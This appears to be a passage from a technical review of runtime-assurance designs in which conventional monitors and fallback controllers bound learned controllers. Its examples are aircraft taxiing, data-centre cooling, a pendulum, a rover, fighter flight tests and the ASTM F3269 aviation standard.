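- The computer-vision monitor detects the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and acts only if the other two are unavailable.

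The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.01 m/s shifts the estimated position by 0.6 m, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts it by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate to issue a normal, slow or halt command. The manager considers the aircraft's current position and where it would end up if it stopped. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

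The system uses the confidence of its three position monitors to determine which one enforces. If the GPS monitor reports an error of 0.5 m but is actually off by 5 m, while the vision monitor correctly reports an error of 1 m, the selector chooses GPS and the aircraft could leave the runway. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. The proof covers the selection logic but not the accuracy of the confidence values.

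A fourth monitor is advisory and checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The contingency manager uses it to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command. A halted aircraft needs such a signal because it cannot return to the centre line while standing still. This advice is safe if the position monitors must also allow the aircraft to move, but not if the network's confidence alone is enough.

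Collins tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer gives no counts over many runs and does not say whether the tests used an aircraft or a simulator. The tests are therefore evidence that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the parts are.

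### Commercial cooling

Cooling is the clearest commercial use of a learned controller with a conventional fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a DeepMind system that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the energy use of different settings, and the system chose the settings with the lowest predicted use among those that met the safety limits.

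The system also estimated its confidence in each candidate action and discarded those with low confidence. The chosen action then had to stay within limits set by the operators, which were checked first in the cloud and again in the data centre's local control system. The confidence estimate was advisory, because if it had stuck at its highest value, the system might have chosen poor settings but both checks would still have applied. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the building automation system's conventional rules then took over.

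Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30%, and noted that they had given up some savings by deliberately keeping the system within a narrow operating range. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later reported savings of about 9% and 13% in tests of a reinforcement learning controller at two other facilities.

These results show that a learned policy can be worth using even with strict limits and a fallback controller. They are weaker evidence about safety under time pressure, because a large building's temperature changes slowly. The local controller usually has minutes to correct a bad setting, whereas a fallback controller in a diving fighter aircraft has seconds.

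### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested two Simplex systems on hardware. In both, the learned network and the safety functions ran in separate virtual machines on the same chip. The safety functions' virtual machine controlled the motors, so a crash or cyberattack in the learned network's virtual machine could not directly affect them.

The first system balances a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. Its network learned in simulation through an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the networks that earn the most reward and varies them. The monitor combines the two angles and their speeds, x, into an index

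xᵀPx

where P is a matrix that the engineers computed for the fallback controller. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and the fallback can recover from any state where it is below 1. The forward switch happens when the index reaches 1, and control returns to the network when it falls below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so at 0.1 the pendulum is still about √0.1, or 32%, of the way to the boundary.

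When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The fallback controller took over, brought the pendulum back near upright, and returned control to the network. This is a favourable case for a rule based only on the pendulum's state, because the push was over by the time the network resumed control.

The pendulum system also departs from the safety proof. Its monitor checks the present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires it to predict the next one. They omitted the prediction to save computing time and because the estimated region was much smaller than the true one. They report that no network action ever carried the pendulum from inside the region to an unrecoverable state. The system had little time to spare, as the slowest cycle in 10,000 measurements took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms control period. The monitor can also switch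 to the fallback if the network's output is late.

The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained its policy in simulation, and the policy worked on the real rover without further training. The monitor uses only a laser scanner, because distances estimated from camera images are less reliable. It defines three zones around the rover:

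- An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s.
- An obstacle in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s.
- An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop.

The speed limits leave the policy in charge of steering and lift automatically when the obstacle is no longer in the zone. Only the stop takes all control from the policy, and it lasts until a person ends it. Requiring a person to end the stop rules out rapid oscillation at an obstacle, but someone has to be available.

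The policy never commands more than 1 m/s, so only the inner zone has any effect in normal driving. To test the other zones, the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. The researchers also simulated a cyberattack by doubling the policy's commands. The rover swerved more, probably because the policy had never driven at such speeds, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

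The engineers made the side zones smaller than the front zone because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. The side zones are safe at the policy's normal speed but would protect less at 3 m/s. Neither system used a confidence estimate, which Nesti and colleagues leave to future work. The experiments therefore support state-based switching on real hardware but provide no evidence about advice.

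### Flight tests of AI agents

Flight tests in 2026 put AI agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that an agent from Lockheed Martin evaded a simulated missile in February. The agent trained in simulation, and people supervised it and could override it throughout, according to Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. In another experiment, AI agents used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target. The aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*.

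These accounts do not say that the agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and none describes an automatic monitor with a fallback controller. For the missile test, they mention human supervision as the safeguard. The flights are good evidence that AI agents can fly a real fighter aircraft, but they do not test a rule for switching control or returning it.

### What the aviation standard requires

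ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for aircraft that contain functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. The standards organisation ASTM first published it in 2017, and *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) is the second edition. The "complex function", the standard's term for the untrusted part, can be a neural network, off-the-shelf software or even a human pilot. The standard's worked examples include ground collision avoidance.

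If the monitor finds that the complex function is malfunctioning or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, it must disengage that function and start a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the main requirements, as they stood while the second edition was in preparation:

- The monitor, the switch and the fallback need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If a neural network does a job at the highest level of criticality, engineers must develop the monitor to the highest level too.
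- Every condition in which the complex function operates needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or forbid operation there.
- Safety components may not use data from an unassured source directly. They must first process the data and check them for consistency.

The last requirement applies to a neural network's estimate of its own confidence, which is unassured data that a monitor could use only after such checks. A consistency check can detect a value that is out of range, out of date or in conflict with other measurements. It will often miss an estimate that looks normal but is far too high, which is the error most likely to return control too soon.

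The ASTM standard also distinguishes the limits that the aircraft must never exceed from the threshold that triggers the monitor. The threshold has to come before the limits so that the fallback can act in time despite delays in the sensors, the monitor and the switch. The standard defines any violation of the limits as a failure of the whole safety system, whichever controller caused it.

Returning control is optional. Nagarajan and colleagues write that it "may be desirable" once the aircraft is back in its normal operating region, and that engineers must consider chattering (oscillation). The 2017 edition treated repeated use of the fallback in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not performing properly, which is another reason to limit the number of returns. It also advised manufacturers to minimise false alarms because they undermine users' confidence.

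Cofer explains that one hope for the standard is that manufacturers could improve a learned component without recertifying the whole aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues likewise write that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. This is correct for a monitor that enforces the recoverable region, but not for one that catches only some dangers, like the monitor on Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.
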